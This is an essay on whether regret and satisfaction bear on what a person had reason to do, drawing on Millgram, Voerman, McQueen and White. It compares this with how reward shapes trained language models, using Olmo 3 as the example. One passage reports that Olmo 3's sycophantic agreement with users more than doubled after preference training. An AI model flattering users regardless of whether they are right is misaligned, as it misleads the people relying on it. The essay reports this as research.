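# What Responses to Outcomes Show: Regret, Practical Reasons and the Values of Trained Systems

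## Basic ideas about reasons, regret and reward

Regret and satisfaction are feelings about how things have turned out. Some philosophers think these feelings bear on what a person had reason to do, while others think they bear only on what the person now thinks or feels about the outcome. People who train artificial intelligence systems have a related problem. They shape a system by scoring its outputs and want to know what the finished system tends to pursue, which is not obvious from either the scores or the outputs.

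Ruth, a chemistry teacher, leaves her school for a job at a drug company. The job pays a third more, and she no longer spends her evenings marking. Four months in, the work bores her, she misses her pupils, and she regrets the move. Her regret might bear on the reasons themselves, so that she had less reason to move than she would have had if the job had suited her. It might have changed only her judgement, so that she now thinks she chose badly, while the reasons stay whatever they were. Or she may be in a low mood that will pass and has no bearing on the choice. "I regret moving" could express any of these, so it helps to distinguish the terms first.

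### Reasons, and judgements about reasons

A practical reason is a consideration that counts for or against doing something. Ruth's higher pay is a reason for her to move, and the loss of her pupils is a reason against. Neither decides the matter alone; what she ought to do depends on how all such considerations weigh against one another. (The phrase without "a" means something else. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, use it for the general human capacity to work out by reflection what to do. A person can have plenty of that capacity and very little reason to change jobs.)

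Philosophers call considerations of this kind normative reasons and distinguish them from motivating reasons, which are the reasons a person acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a corrupt finance minister who taxes sugary drinks because the tax will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. This is her motivating reason, but it doesn't favour the tax. The likely fall in child obesity is a normative reason for the tax, whether or not she considers it.

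A practical judgement is an agent's judgement about what he or she has reason to do, and it may be mistaken. If Ruth moves because she believes the company offers a generous pension, and it offers none, she judged that she had a reason she did not have. (Some philosophers would say that she had a "subjective" reason, meaning that the move was reasonable given her belief.) She can also miss a reason she does have, for example because she never learned that her school was about to make her head of department.

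Philosophers disagree about whether a fact can bear on what you ought to do if you could not have known it. In Judith Thomson's well-known example, flipping a light switch when you get home will, through a freak coincidence, badly burn your neighbour. The burn seems to count strongly against flipping the switch, yet you could not foresee it. Some philosophers conclude that a fact bears on what you ought to do only if you know it or could know it. Others say that you ought to leave the switch alone relative to all the facts, but may flip it relative to what you know. Ruth's boredom raises a similar problem. If all the facts count, the dullness of the job was a reason against taking it from the start, and her later unhappiness may be how she found out. If the only facts that count are those a person knows or could know, and nobody could have told her that the job would bore her, then its dullness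 was not a reason at the time, however unhappy she is now.

An end is something a person wants for its own sake. Ruth may want the extra pay only so that she can buy a flat, while she wants to teach for no further purpose. On desire-based accounts of reasons, a fact is a reason for someone because it helps explain how an action would achieve something that person desires. For example, Ronnie loves to dance, so if tonight's party will include dancing, that counts in favour of his going. Value-based accounts tie reasons to ends that are good, whether or not the person wants them. A change in what Ruth wants will therefore change what she has reason to do from then on if her reasons rest on her desires, but it need not if they rest on what is valuable.

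### Regret and its neighbours

An affective response is a feeling about an action or its result, such as satisfaction, regret, guilt or boredom. Ruth has at least two: boredom with the work in front of her, and regret, which involves a comparison with something that did not happen.

Richardson (2025), in *An encompassing account of regret*, describes a person who compares two states of affairs. She takes one as settled (Ruth works at the company) and the other as possible but not actual (Ruth is still at the school). The settled one is worse with respect to something she values, here her teaching. Richardson calls this a situation for regret. Regret itself occurs when the person feels the discomfort the situation causes.

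Regret involves a feeling, whereas a judgement that something is regrettable need not. You may truthfully say you regret a decision because you think it was a poor one, yet feel nothing. A personnel officer who "regrets to inform you" that you did not get the job may have neither the feeling nor the judgement. A person can also have the feeling without the judgement. In *Cousins of Regret*, Morton (2017) compares stubborn regret, which persists even though the person thinks on reflection that the action was right, to the terror some people feel at a tiny spider they know is harmless. So Ruth's regret does not by itself commit her to the judgement that she should have stayed.

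Nor does it require a mistake. Someone who knowingly picks the lesser of two evils can regret the choice while thinking it correct, since what was chosen is still an evil. Richardson counts as regret even the pang that the philosopher Kieran Setiya describes when he imagines the life he might have had as a doctor or a poet, though he does not believe that either life would have been better. (Setiya himself says only that the feeling is "not unlike regret".)

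Philosophers disagree about how broadly to use the word "regret". For Richardson, a person can regret that the dinosaurs died out, provided that it affects something she cares about. McQueen (2017), in *When should we regret?*, uses the narrower notion of agent-regret, in which people are pained by a decision of their own and reproach themselves for it. The term comes from Bernard Williams, who used it more loosely. His example is a lorry driver who drives safely, hits a child, and feels a kind of regret that no bystander would. Williams took the thought behind regret in general to be something like "how much better if it had been otherwise"; *Reasons for Regret* amends this for agent-regret to "how much better if *I had done* otherwise". Whether regret bears on what a person had reason to do is a question about regret over one's own decisions, so only regret like Ruth's is relevant here.

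Disappointment requires an unmet hope or expectation. Ruth is disappointed if she expected interesting work, but she could regret having gone even if she had expected little. Remorse, in Morton's account, involves imagining a point of view that attends to how the action affected someone else, and judging from that person's situation. Ruth might feel remorse if she thinks of a pupil who gave up chemistry after she left mid-year. Morton treats shame and guilt similarly. A person who feels shame imagines an observer who finds the action less than admirable, while a person who feels guilt imagines an authority who condemns it. These feelings can occur together, and Richardson sees no difficulty in someone feeling both regret and shame about the same thing.

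Merely wishing that things had gone otherwise is weaker than any of them. Ruth can wish that the company had put her on a better project without being pained by her decision to join it. In McQueen's example, Sam, a diner who enjoys trying new food, orders an exotic dish and is promptly sick. McQueen thinks she had good reason to order it and should resist the regret, but she may still wish that she were less adventurous. Richardson would add that regret does not require the wish either, because the discomfort is enough.

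### Reward, with one language model as the example

A language model is a program that takes in a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It produces an answer by picking tokens one after another. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute released the data and the intermediate versions from every stage of its training along with the finished models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). It comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that determine the probabilities.

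Olmo 3 first learned to predict text, from up to 5.9 trillion tokens in the opening phase alone. All training after this base training is called post-training. For the version that writes out its reasoning, post-training had three stages, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes for the Olmo family. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. The last stage, reinforcement learning, is the first to use reward in the strict sense.

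A reward is a number that a training process assigns to a system's output and uses to adjust the system. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. In its most general form, it gives a reward for every combination of situation, action and result. A policy is the system's probability of taking each action in each situation. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to language models. The situation is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and an action is the next token, so the policy is the language model itself.

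Suppose the prompt is a competition problem that Clay and colleagues use: count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The model writes several answers. A checking program gives a score of 1 to each answer whose final result is 117, the correct count, and 0 to the rest. The training process then changes the model's parameters slightly to make answers like the successful ones more probable, while a penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its starting version. The process then repeats with the next prompt.

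Many tasks have no answer that a program can check. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, handles these with a second language model, the reward model. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, developers train this model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward.

A reward can act only on what the policy produces, so the result depends a good deal on how the model behaves before training. Clay and colleagues rewarded several models for writing a particular line from a film. Qwen2-7B, which started with about a 3.5% chance of producing the line, made no progress for about 40 training steps and then learned it. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. They also found that a model can learn to do things it almost never did before if the reward gives credit for near misses.

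Post-training can also change tendencies that nobody was scoring. Olmo 3's preference stage included 125,000 pairs in which the chosen answer came from a large model and the rejected answer from a much smaller one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in the smaller Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with users whether or not they are right) more than doubled after this stage and stayed up through reinforcement learning. This would have been hard to predict from the rule for choosing the pairs, which has nothing to do with flattery.

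### What separates the two

A low reward differs from regret mainly in where it comes from. Ruth's regret is her own response, and it depends on what she values and how she pictures both her present life and the one she gave up. A reward comes from outside the model. In the problem above, the checking program assigns it after the answer is complete, and the text the model works from does not include the score. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes Olmo 3's reinforcement learning as two separate workloads, with a generator that produced the answers and a trainer that computed the changes to the parameters.

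The reward therefore changes the system whether or not the system represents it. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) imagines a person who presses a button each time a machine puts rubbish in a bin. Pressing the button strengthens whatever processing led to the rubbish going in, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The machine needs no concept of the button for this to happen, though Turner allows that a system may come to represent its reward. Turner is writing about methods that adjust the policy directly from reward, as Olmo 3's reinforcement learning does.

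Regret also leads to change much less reliably than reward does. Ruth may feel terrible for a year and change nothing. Training uses a reward directly to update the model's parameters, although the model learns very little from prompts it nearly always gets right, and Olmo 3's developers removed such prompts.

### Two questions

The first question about feedback from outcomes is whether regret or satisfaction changes what a person like Ruth has reason to do, or only what she judges or feels. In *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, Millgram (1993) takes pleasure and displeasure to be fallible evidence of what is desirable. On this view, Ruth's unhappiness is a sign that her judgement may have been wrong. McQueen holds that a decision was justified if the reasons available at the time supported it, whatever she feels later. A third answer is that living with an outcome can change a person's ends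 and so give her new reasons. Sceptics reply that feelings about outcomes are too unreliable to carry much weight in any of these ways.

The other question is whether an observer can tell what a system trained by reward values from its training signal and behaviour, and whether the finding will still hold later. A value here is a lasting tendency to favour some results over others. One answer is that a system will value reward, or whatever its reward function measures, because training selects for that. Turner argues that reward shapes a system but does not normally become what the system pursues. Others infer a reward function that would explain the system's behaviour, but several different functions may fit equally well, however much behaviour they observe. Others fit a ranking to a model's stated choices between outcomes, which leaves open whether the ranking guides what the model does.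 Some are hopeful that findings will last because a system's values settle as it becomes more capable, while others caution that values can shift with further training or just a change of setting.

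## Satisfaction and regret as evidence about what one has reason to do

Ruth wants higher pay so that she can buy a flat. She probably wants the flat for the sake of something else, but the chain must end at something she wants for no further reason. If nothing supports that last desire, any conclusion she draws from it looks as arbitrary as a whim. Beliefs seem better off, because people can check some of them by looking. In *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, Millgram argues that people can check their desires in much the same way, using pleasure and displeasure instead of looking. If he is right, Ruth's boredom at the drug company is evidence about the job as well as a fact about her mood.

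### Learning what to want

Millgram's main example is Michelle, an acquaintance who works for a company that looks after plants in offices. When one of the trees lost almost all its leaves, Michelle tried to save it because she thought keeping down replacement costs was part of her job. She pruned it, cleared away the dead material, watered it carefully and applied rooting hormone. The tree recovered, and she found this "a big thrill". She concluded that she liked the challenge of reviving living things, and that her next job would involve caring for them.

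Michelle's original reason had nothing to do with the pleasures of tending trees. She finished with two new ends, looking after trees and, more generally, bringing living things back to health. Millgram thinks she learned something, and did not merely acquire a new taste, because she could give reasons for these ends.

His other example concerns displeasure. Pat was waiting tables in New York to support herself as a dancer. She started each job with enthusiasm, but soon found things to hate about it, fought with the boss and lost the job. Each job was shorter than the last. She became unable to pay the rent or run errands, and she cried a lot. It took her a long time to see what was making her miserable. Eventually she noticed that the things that were good for her were going well and easily. On the first day of another job, she quit before taking an order. She now works for an architect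 and dances in the evenings. By her own account, she took her despair as a sign that she was doing the wrong thing, and she gave up waitressing for that reason, not simply to stop feeling bad.

Millgram's argument from these cases starts by comparing wanting with believing. Someone who believes there is milk in the refrigerator is wrong if there is none. Likewise, he thinks, someone who wants a thing is committed to its being desirable. If a man says he wants something but insists that it would bring only disappointment and do nobody any good, other people will start to doubt that he wants it. The good need not be his own, and he can want the thing even if he thinks it undesirable on balance. Not everyone accepts this premise, but Millgram says in a note that he uses it only to introduce his account of pleasure, which does not depend on it.

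He then asks what such a commitment involves in practice. If Ruth believes that there is milk in the refrigerator, she expects that when she opens the door she will find herself believing that a carton is there. She doesn't infer this second belief. It may depend on background knowledge, since she has to know what a milk carton is, and she may later withdraw it. But if someone challenges it, she has no premises to offer, only a feeling of conviction. Millgram calls such beliefs "rock-bottom". A person who wants something usually has a similar expectation that when she gets it, she will find it desirable and won't wish she had never heard of it.

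Millgram takes pleasure to be this finding. To take pleasure in something is to judge, while experiencing it and without inferring it from anything else, that it is desirable. Displeasure is the opposite judgement. Pleasure therefore cannot be a sensation like warmth or an itch, because sensations are not right or wrong about anything. Millgram treats it as a feeling, which a person can have without noticing, just as someone can be depressed without realising it. Michelle may have been too busy pruning to notice how much she was enjoying herself.

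Such judgements can be wrong. Millgram mentions the drug addict, whose pleasure does not correspond to anything desirable. A person also doesn't always expect to enjoy what she thinks desirable. She may support a policy for good reasons but expect to see only its unfortunate side effects. Millgram doesn't think these cases make pleasure useless as evidence, just as conjurors' tricks don't make eyesight useless.

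The last step is to generalise from particular judgements. Millgram later called this practical induction and developed it in *Practical Induction* (1997). Buckareff gives an example in his review of the book, *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*. He has drunk many pints of Guinness and each was worth drinking, so he concludes that Guinness is worth drinking. Millgram thinks people need this kind of reasoning because they keep meeting situations that their existing desires have not prepared them for. They can also draw on other people's experience, as when a friend recommends a play.

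Michelle's own induction is rather weak. She went from one tree, which happened to recover, to living things in general. A fairer trial would have included some that died. Pat had held a run of similar jobs, so she had better grounds for a conclusion about waitressing than Ruth had, after four months, for one about industrial chemistry. But Millgram needs only the claim that a person can learn what to want in this way, and can do it better or worse, so his argument doesn't depend on Michelle having reasoned well.

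### Did Michelle only learn a means to pleasure?

Instrumentalists, who think that all practical reasoning consists in finding means to ends one already has, can describe Michelle differently. On their account, she wanted pleasure all along, as everyone does. She discovered by ordinary induction that reviving trees gave her pleasure, so she decided to revive them. She learned a fact about what pleases her and acquired no new end.

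One of several replies in *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* is that Michelle says she wants to tend trees, not that she wants to get pleasure from tending them. This is weak on its own, since people often misdescribe their motives. A better reply uses the earlier comparison with belief. People who investigate a question usually finish with more convictions than they started with, yet nobody supposes that they investigate in order to feel convinced. Investigators want to know the truth, and they use the feeling of conviction as a guide to it. Millgram thinks that those who take pleasure to be everyone's goal make a similar mistake.

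Millgram imagines a man who knows that he can't help believing well-groomed young men who carry attaché cases and sound sincere. If the man seeks them out just to acquire convictions, without caring which ones, he will find it hard to believe them once he knows what he is doing. Millgram thinks the same happens with pleasure. If a person arranges to have pleasures while thinking that they don't respond to anything worth having, they come to seem hollow and soon stop being pleasures. Michelle, by contrast, could know exactly how she had come to care about trees and go on enjoying them.

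This seems right about friendship or work, but less so about simpler pleasures. People take hot baths because baths feel nice, and the baths still feel nice when people admit that this is why they take them. Millgram discusses a similar case, a man who wants chocolate cake because it will be pleasant. Millgram answers that the man wants the sensations of eating the cake, and that his pleasure consists in finding those sensations desirable. He concedes that this answer is somewhat forced.

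An instrumentalist could also drop the claim about pleasure and say that Michelle had always wanted absorbing work, which trees turned out to provide. Millgram answers with the example of a shopper who wants a blender and, after some thought, wants a food processor instead. Getting a food processor is not a way of getting a blender, so the instrumentalist says that the shopper really wanted a smart gadget for the kitchen counter. When the shopper thinks further and decides to spend the money on expensive spices, the instrumentalist has to say that the desire was for excitement in the kitchen. Each time the shopper's reasoning changes course, the instrumentalist has to make the supposed earlier desire more general, and it naturally ends up as a desire for pleasure or happiness. But Millgram thinks happiness is no use as a starting point until one has worked out what it would consist in, and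 working that out is already reasoning about ends.

Millgram's reply in the 1997 book is similar. As Buckareff explains, the objection there draws on Gilbert Harman's principle that if ordinary reasoning about facts is enough to reach a conclusion, one should not credit the person with a special practical kind of reasoning. On this view, the Guinness drinker predicts that he will enjoy a pint, happens to want a beer of that sort, and goes to the pub. Millgram answers that anyone who redescribes all practical induction this way must each time supply both a purely factual conclusion and an existing desire that fits it. He argues that people in a new area of life have no such desire. Buckareff is not certain that this answer succeeds, because at least some of the conclusions look to him like predictions, which ordinarily come from reasoning about facts.

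His doubt is reasonable for the beer. It is harder to defend in Michelle's case, because it isn't clear what relevant desire she had beforehand, apart from a wish for worthwhile work that was too general to give her much guidance. The two positions are closer in another of Millgram's examples. He wants an entertaining evening, and a mime troupe called Mummenschanz is in town. A friend tells him that they mime inanimate objects, which doesn't help, but he can find out whether this is entertaining by going to see it. An instrumentalist will point out that he already wanted to be entertained, though he couldn't tell from that desire what would entertain him. Both sides can therefore accept that Michelle's thrill was evidence of something. They disagree about whether it was evidence of what will please her, as the instrumentalist thinks, or of what is worth pursuing, as Millgram does.

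### Disagreement and boredom

People's pleasures differ more than one might expect if pleasure were a kind of observation. Two people who look in the same refrigerator will agree on whether there is milk in it, but one of them may love a mime show that the other dislikes.

Millgram thinks the contrast is smaller than it looks. To him, a character in one of Pedro Almodóvar's films looks like a Picasso. Some people he has spoken to see the resemblance and others don't, and he isn't quite willing to say that the others are wrong. Meanwhile, enough people enjoy the same things to support large industries. He explains much of the remaining disagreement by saying that different things are desirable for different people. If Ruth hates the laboratory work and the chemist at the next bench loves it, both may be right.

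This explanation is plausible for jobs, but Millgram can't apply it everywhere. If he did, nobody's pleasure would ever be mistaken, and he needs the addict's pleasure to be mistaken. He admits that in some cases the explanation won't fit and we still won't want to correct anyone, but he expects the disagreement in those cases to matter little. That seems optimistic, since people's feelings also differ about eating meat, for example, and it matters a good deal who is right about that.

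Boredom raises a different difficulty. A person who keeps finding milk in the refrigerator becomes surer that it is there, whereas a person who keeps having the same pleasure often tires of it. Millgram replies that the milk in the refrigerator stays the same, but the twentieth cup of milk really is less desirable than the first, so someone who enjoys it less is judging correctly. He compares this to asking a bank for a record of one's account when the bank charges three dollars each time. Each record shows less money, because there is less. (He adds that some pleasures grow with repetition, such as tasting wine.)

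The reply works, but it makes Ruth's boredom harder to interpret. The job may never have been worth taking, or it may have been worth four months of her time but not a fifth. In the second case, her boredom is accurate and her original judgement was partly right. Her displeasure is a judgement about her current work, and she needs some further thought to judge from it whether she decided well in the spring.

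### Can people want things at will?

The 1997 book also contains a more general argument against instrumentalism, which *Instrumentalism and Desiring at Will* (Shemmer, 2005) sets out and criticises. According to the argument, if desires gave people reasons without depending on any further fact, a person could rationally want whatever she chose, whenever she chose. People can't do this, so desires must depend on something else for their justification. Millgram says they depend on feelings of pleasure, which in turn depend on what is desirable.

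An instrumentalist may answer that people can't want things at will because of a limit on their abilities, like the one that stops them holding their breath for an hour. In response, Millgram imagines a pill that could produce any desire one liked. He thinks that a person who took it would find it crazy to act on the result. But part of what makes something a desire is that the person who has it takes herself to have some reason to act on it. So whatever the pill produced would not be a desire, and wanting things at will would be impossible in principle.

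Shemmer replies that we can't tell whether the new state gives the person a reason until we know what it is. If it is a real desire, she has a reason to act on it, however she came by it. If it isn't, the pill has failed, but people may still be able to produce real desires some other way. He also explains why we seldom notice anyone doing this. Changing one's desires would be one more action open to a rational person, and she would do it only when her other aims gave her reason to, just as she doesn't act on every desire she has. *Desiring at will and humeanism in practical reason* (2004) makes the related claim that the usual assumption that people can't directly control their desires "has little in its support".

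The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker raised a simpler objection. If people could change their taste for broccoli at will, they could change their desire to eat it at will, so the obstacle is only a fact about human psychology. Shemmer thinks this concedes too much, because the desire to eat broccoli would still depend on its tasting good, which is close to what Millgram says about desires in general. A proper test would need something that a person wants for its own sake.

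Shemmer seems right that the pill can't settle the matter, since whether an unsupported desire gives a reason is what the two sides disagree about. But his own position has the odd consequence that if Ruth could decide to want laboratory work for its own sake, she would then have a reason to stay, without having learned anything new about the work. Millgram's account of pleasure doesn't depend on the pill argument. Ruth's boredom could be evidence about her job even if some of her other desires gave her reasons without any support.

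### Feelings that overturn a judgement

Voerman (2011), in *On the Disconfirmation of Practical Judgements*, asks how a person can find out that a judgement about what to do was wrong. He imagines a bus driver in Montgomery, Alabama, who thinks it right to make black passengers give up their seats to white ones, and who later in life campaigns for racial equality. The driver seems to have discovered that his earlier judgement was false, not just changed his preferences. Ordinary facts can show that someone has chosen the wrong means to an end, but it is less obvious what could show that the end was wrong.

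Voerman's answer, which he calls the Affective Response View, is that people discover such mistakes through feelings they did not expect. For example, a thief judges that he has good reason to steal from someone and expects to feel little guilt, but afterwards he feels overwhelming guilt and begins to doubt his judgement. Voerman thinks that people who act on their own judgement generally expect their feelings about the results to roughly match the feelings that move them to act. His example of Carol, who is deciding whether to change jobs, shows how rough the match can be. She has desires on both sides, and she may expect to feel worse at first because of the stress. But if she moves, she expects to feel better in the long run than she would have felt by staying. If, after a while, her feelings give her reason to believe otherwise, they may disconfirm her judgement.

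This does not mean that Carol's aim is to have good feelings. Voerman also describes Jack, who is in a hurry and walks past an injured person in the street. Later Jack is ashamed, and learns through his shame that helping mattered more to him than he had thought. He concludes that he should have helped, but he doesn't mean that he should have done so to avoid feeling ashamed. He already had the reason to help when he walked past, and the shame changed his judgement.

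Feelings about an outcome don't settle what a person had reason to do until the person interprets them. Suppose a student asks a question in class that turns out not to be very intelligent, and he is more embarrassed than he expected. He might conclude that he shouldn't have asked, or just as reasonably that he embarrasses easily and was still right to ask, since he won't learn by keeping quiet. His embarrassment is no better as evidence of what he had reason to do than the curiosity that made him ask.

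Suppose he decides that he was wrong to ask, and next time says nothing. He avoids further embarrassment, but he leaves the course with his curiosity unsatisfied, and this frustrates him, again more than he expected. Now he has to interpret the frustration. Perhaps he should look up the answer himself, or perhaps he should not let fear of embarrassment stop him from asking. In the second case, he was right to ask the original question and misread his embarrassment. Voerman thinks this process never reaches a final result.

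The student used his frustration to correct his embarrassment. Voerman thinks that only other feelings can justify a person in judging that a feeling was inappropriate, which is probably the most disputable part of his account. Suppose Ruth learns that a medicine she takes causes low spirits. This seems to give her a good reason to discount her misery, and it isn't a feeling. Voerman could reply that in that case her misery was never a response to the job, and so was never evidence about it. He raises a harder case himself, that of an unmarried man whose feelings on the whole favour his promiscuous life, but who believes on religious grounds that he ought not to live it. Voerman has to say that the man's judgement is false, incoherent or really a judgement of some other kind. The man would say that his feelings are the wrong test, and Voerman acknowledges that such a person would have to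 reject his account.

Voerman accepts this result because he thinks reasons depend on the person who has them. The main alternative is that people discover mistaken ends by applying principles of pure reason, such as a requirement to act only on principles that everyone could adopt. Such principles would have to lead every conceivable agent to the same ends, whatever it originally wanted, and Voerman doubts that they could, because they are so formal. Feelings, by contrast, depend on the psychology of whoever has them, so they are evidence about that person. He concludes that what people have reason to do depends on what they would want if they were well informed, reasoned without mistakes and were in control of themselves.

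Marc and David, for example, both eat meat. Marc gets to know Sharon, a vegetarian, and begins to feel guilty about it. David discusses the matter at length with both of them and feels no guilt. Voerman's view allows that Marc was wrong to think eating meat acceptable and that David is not wrong to think so. Someone who feels no guilt can still be wrong, however. Voerman thinks an SS officer would have felt horror at what he was doing if his upbringing and training had not prevented it, and so was wrong about his own reasons. This claim about the officer is empirical, and Voerman supports it mainly by pointing to how much psychology human beings share. If aliens with no capacity for sympathy came to exterminate us, nothing could show that they were wrong about their reasons. Voerman would have to say the same about an officer who really had no disposition to feel horror.

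The account explains why people who discover a mistake of this kind tend to behave differently afterwards, since a feeling about a result is also a motive. After someone has eaten seven slices of pizza, the discomfort in his stomach both counts against an eighth and puts him off it. But a change in motive is not necessarily a correction, because the student's memory of embarrassment would keep him quiet whether or not he had been right to speak. Voerman also notes that people rarely have unexpected feelings about the views they cherish most, because their feelings depend on those views. The bus driver may have felt comfortable for years, but that was poor evidence that he was right.

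### What people learn about themselves

Foreseen regret has a similar weakness. *Revelatory Regret and the Standpoint of the Agent* (White 2017) discusses Nomy Arpaly's example of Emily, who is doing a doctorate in chemistry and has always judged that she should. She becomes restless and sad and finds it hard to work, but she treats these feelings as a temptation to give up and expects to regret leaving. White imagines that she leaves anyway, on what feels like an impulse, and is surprised to have no regrets. She then learns that she did not value the degree in the way she had thought. Her expectation of regret came from her judgement that she ought to finish, so it could not be an independent check on that judgement.

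A person can also learn from regret they do feel. White adopts Carla Bagnoli's idea that to regret a choice is to value an option one did not choose. His example is Mr Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. Stevens thinks a love affair with a colleague would be beneath the dignity of a great butler, and he ignores Miss Kenton's hints until she marries someone else. Years later she admits that she has sometimes pictured the life they might have had together, and his heart breaks. On White's reading, Stevens discovers that he cared about her more than he had let himself believe, and perhaps more than he cared about dignity. Emily and Stevens are both fictional, so their cases illustrate how people can learn from regret but don't show how often people do.

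Learning what one cares about also does not by itself show what one has reason to do. White does not think that unacknowledged attachments should automatically take priority. He mentions Huckleberry Finn, whose mistaken moral views could make him deeply regret doing the right thing. Huck's regret might be excellent evidence about Huck but thoroughly misleading about whether he should have helped Jim escape from slavery. For Voerman the gap is narrower, because what Huck would care about under good conditions determines what he has reason to do. For Millgram, whether what Huck cares about is desirable is always a further question.

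Regret can change with circumstances too. An academic who stays late to finish an article may be glad of it when she wins a fellowship, and sorry years later when she realises her family relationships have suffered. White suggests that this need not make regret unreliable, since different things that matter to her stand out at different times. But it does mean that any one episode is only limited evidence of what she had reason to do.

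A more modest test applies satisfaction to the desire and leaves open what is valuable. A desire passes if getting what was wanted would also satisfy the person who wanted it. Ruth got what she wanted when she left the school, but she was miserable. On this test, the tedium of the new work was a reason against wanting it, and she could have learned this by trying the work or, with luck, by imagining it accurately beforehand. The test is of little use for desires whose results the person will never experience, such as a wish that one's grandchildren live long lives.

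### How much one regret should count

If regret is fallible evidence, a person can give it too much weight or too little. Voerman gives no numbers for Carol's decision, so these are invented. Suppose that when Carol changes jobs, she is 70% sure the new job is better for her. If it is better, she thinks there is a 30% chance she will come to feel lasting regret anyway, perhaps out of nostalgia. If it is not better, she thinks the chance of lasting regret is 80%.

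Out of 1,000 people in Carol's position, the new job would be better for 700, and 30% of these, or 210 people, would regret the move. It would not be better for the other 300, and 80% of these, or 240 people, would regret it. So if Carol feels lasting regret, she should be about 47% sure that the new job is better for her (210 of the 450 who regret the move). If she feels none, she should be about 89% sure (490 of the 550 who don't regret it).

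The size of the change depends on how much more likely the regret is if she chose badly than if she chose well. Carol might think she is 80% likely to feel miserable in the first few weeks even if the job is better, and 90% likely if it isn't. Early misery should then lower her confidence that the job is better only from 70% to about 67%, which fits Voerman's remark that she may expect to feel worse at first.

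The calculation also suggests that surprise matters less than Voerman implies. Before she moved, Carol gave herself a 45% chance of lasting regret, so the regret can't have surprised her much, but it should still change her mind a good deal. A very surprising feeling might not change her mind at all if it was equally unlikely whether or not she had chosen well. The student's embarrassment surprised him, but he could reasonably conclude that he had learned only how easily he is embarrassed.

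Carol's figures of 30% and 80% depend on how she interprets her own feelings. If she remembers regretting nearly every change she has made, including the good ones, she should raise the 30%. If she raised it to 60%, lasting regret would leave her about 64% sure that the new job is better. Experiments on how people's feelings about outcomes mislead them might give her reason to adjust both figures. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the job has changed what she cares about, so that her regret comes from concerns she did not have when she chose.

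Even at 47%, it doesn't follow that Carol should go back. The chances are close to even, another move would have its own drawbacks, and someone else may be doing her old job by now.

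## The view that later regret does not change earlier reasons

Carol's lasting regret should make her less sure that the new job is better for her. It doesn't show that she was wrong to take it, because she was 70% sure when she decided and could not know how the job would feel. McQueen thinks that people should judge their past decisions by the information they had at the time, and that they would have far fewer regrets if they did.

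### What a person had to go on

McQueen's principle is that nobody should regret a decision that was justified when they made it, however they feel about it later. A decision is justified if it is supported by reasons that were available to the person at the time and that come from her practical identity, roughly the values, projects, roles and commitments she accepts on reflection. In *Regret*, a review of McQueen's later book of the same name, Lewis (2025) explains that information counts as available if the person could fairly easily have been aware of it. So if Ruth could have learned about the company's pension by reading the contract, she can't excuse herself by saying she didn't read it.

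The principle excludes two kinds of reason. One is a reason that existed at the time but that the person could not have known about. Sam, the diner who was sick after ordering an exotic dish, had such a reason not to order it, but only a biochemist with a thorough knowledge of her body could have told her about it.

The other consists of reasons that arose only afterwards. Kim, a 48-year-old investment banker, enjoyed her career until recently. Now she finds it meaningless and wishes she had gone to work for an environmental organisation at 18. But at 18 she wanted to study economics and had no reason to expect her values to change. McQueen thinks her present values give her a good reason to leave banking now, but no reason to reproach her younger self for choosing it.

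Two other people in the paper should accept their regret. David knows he reacts badly to alcohol but, against his better judgement, orders a strong cocktail to impress a date and makes a fool of himself. Joe wanted to study music but chose physics to please his parents. He went on to have a successful career, but his regret is still appropriate because he acted against preferences he knew he had. On this view, how a decision turns out does not determine whether it was a good one.

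Under this principle, a person can reject her regret and still feel it. Rejecting it means telling herself that she has nothing to reproach herself for. The principle also allows people to take foreseeable regret into account beforehand. If you know that you always feel sorry after eating too much, you have a reason to stop now, and you will deserve the regret if you don't.

### A losing bet

A bet makes the principle easier to test, because the reasons for and against taking the bet have exact sizes. Suppose a bag holds 90 white balls and 10 black ones. A player draws one without looking, and wins £100 if it is white or loses £100 if it is black. Her expected gain, the average she would make per draw over many draws, is 0.9 × £100 − 0.1 × £100 = £80.

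If 1,000 people each play once, about 900 will win and 100 will lose. They all had the same information and the same reasons, so it would be strange to say that only the losers decided badly. A loser may feel dreadful and wish she had walked past, but her regret does not change what is in the bag. If she puts the black ball back and can play again, the expected gain is still £80, and she has as much reason to play as before.

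Quitting out of regret would lower a player's expected gain. A player who takes the bet ten times can expect to gain £800. A player who quits after her first loss can expect about £521, because she has about a 65% chance of losing at least once in ten draws and so will play only 6.5 times on average. McQueen makes a similar point about Sam. If she orders something familiar next time because of her regret, she may miss an exotic dish she would have loved.

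The philosopher R. Jay Wallace holds that to regret an action is to form an intention about how one would act if the situation happened again, given what one knows now. The loser would intend to refuse. McQueen objects that such an intention relies on hindsight, so it can conflict with what the person had most reason to do. The loser knows that her last ball was black, but she will have to decide about the next one without knowing its colour.

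The answer changes if she learns something about the odds from losing. Suppose she hasn't counted the balls and has only the stallholder's word for them. She is 90% sure that he is honest, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the bag contains no white balls. Her chance of winning is then 81%, and her expected gain is £62, so she is right to play. She draws a black ball. Out of 1,000 players in her position, 900 have an honest bag, and 90 of them lose. The other 100 have a crooked bag, and all of them lose. Only 90 of the 190 losers had an honest bag, so her chance of winning the next draw is about 43%. She should expect to lose about £15 if she plays again, so she would be wrong to do so, even though she was right to play the first time.

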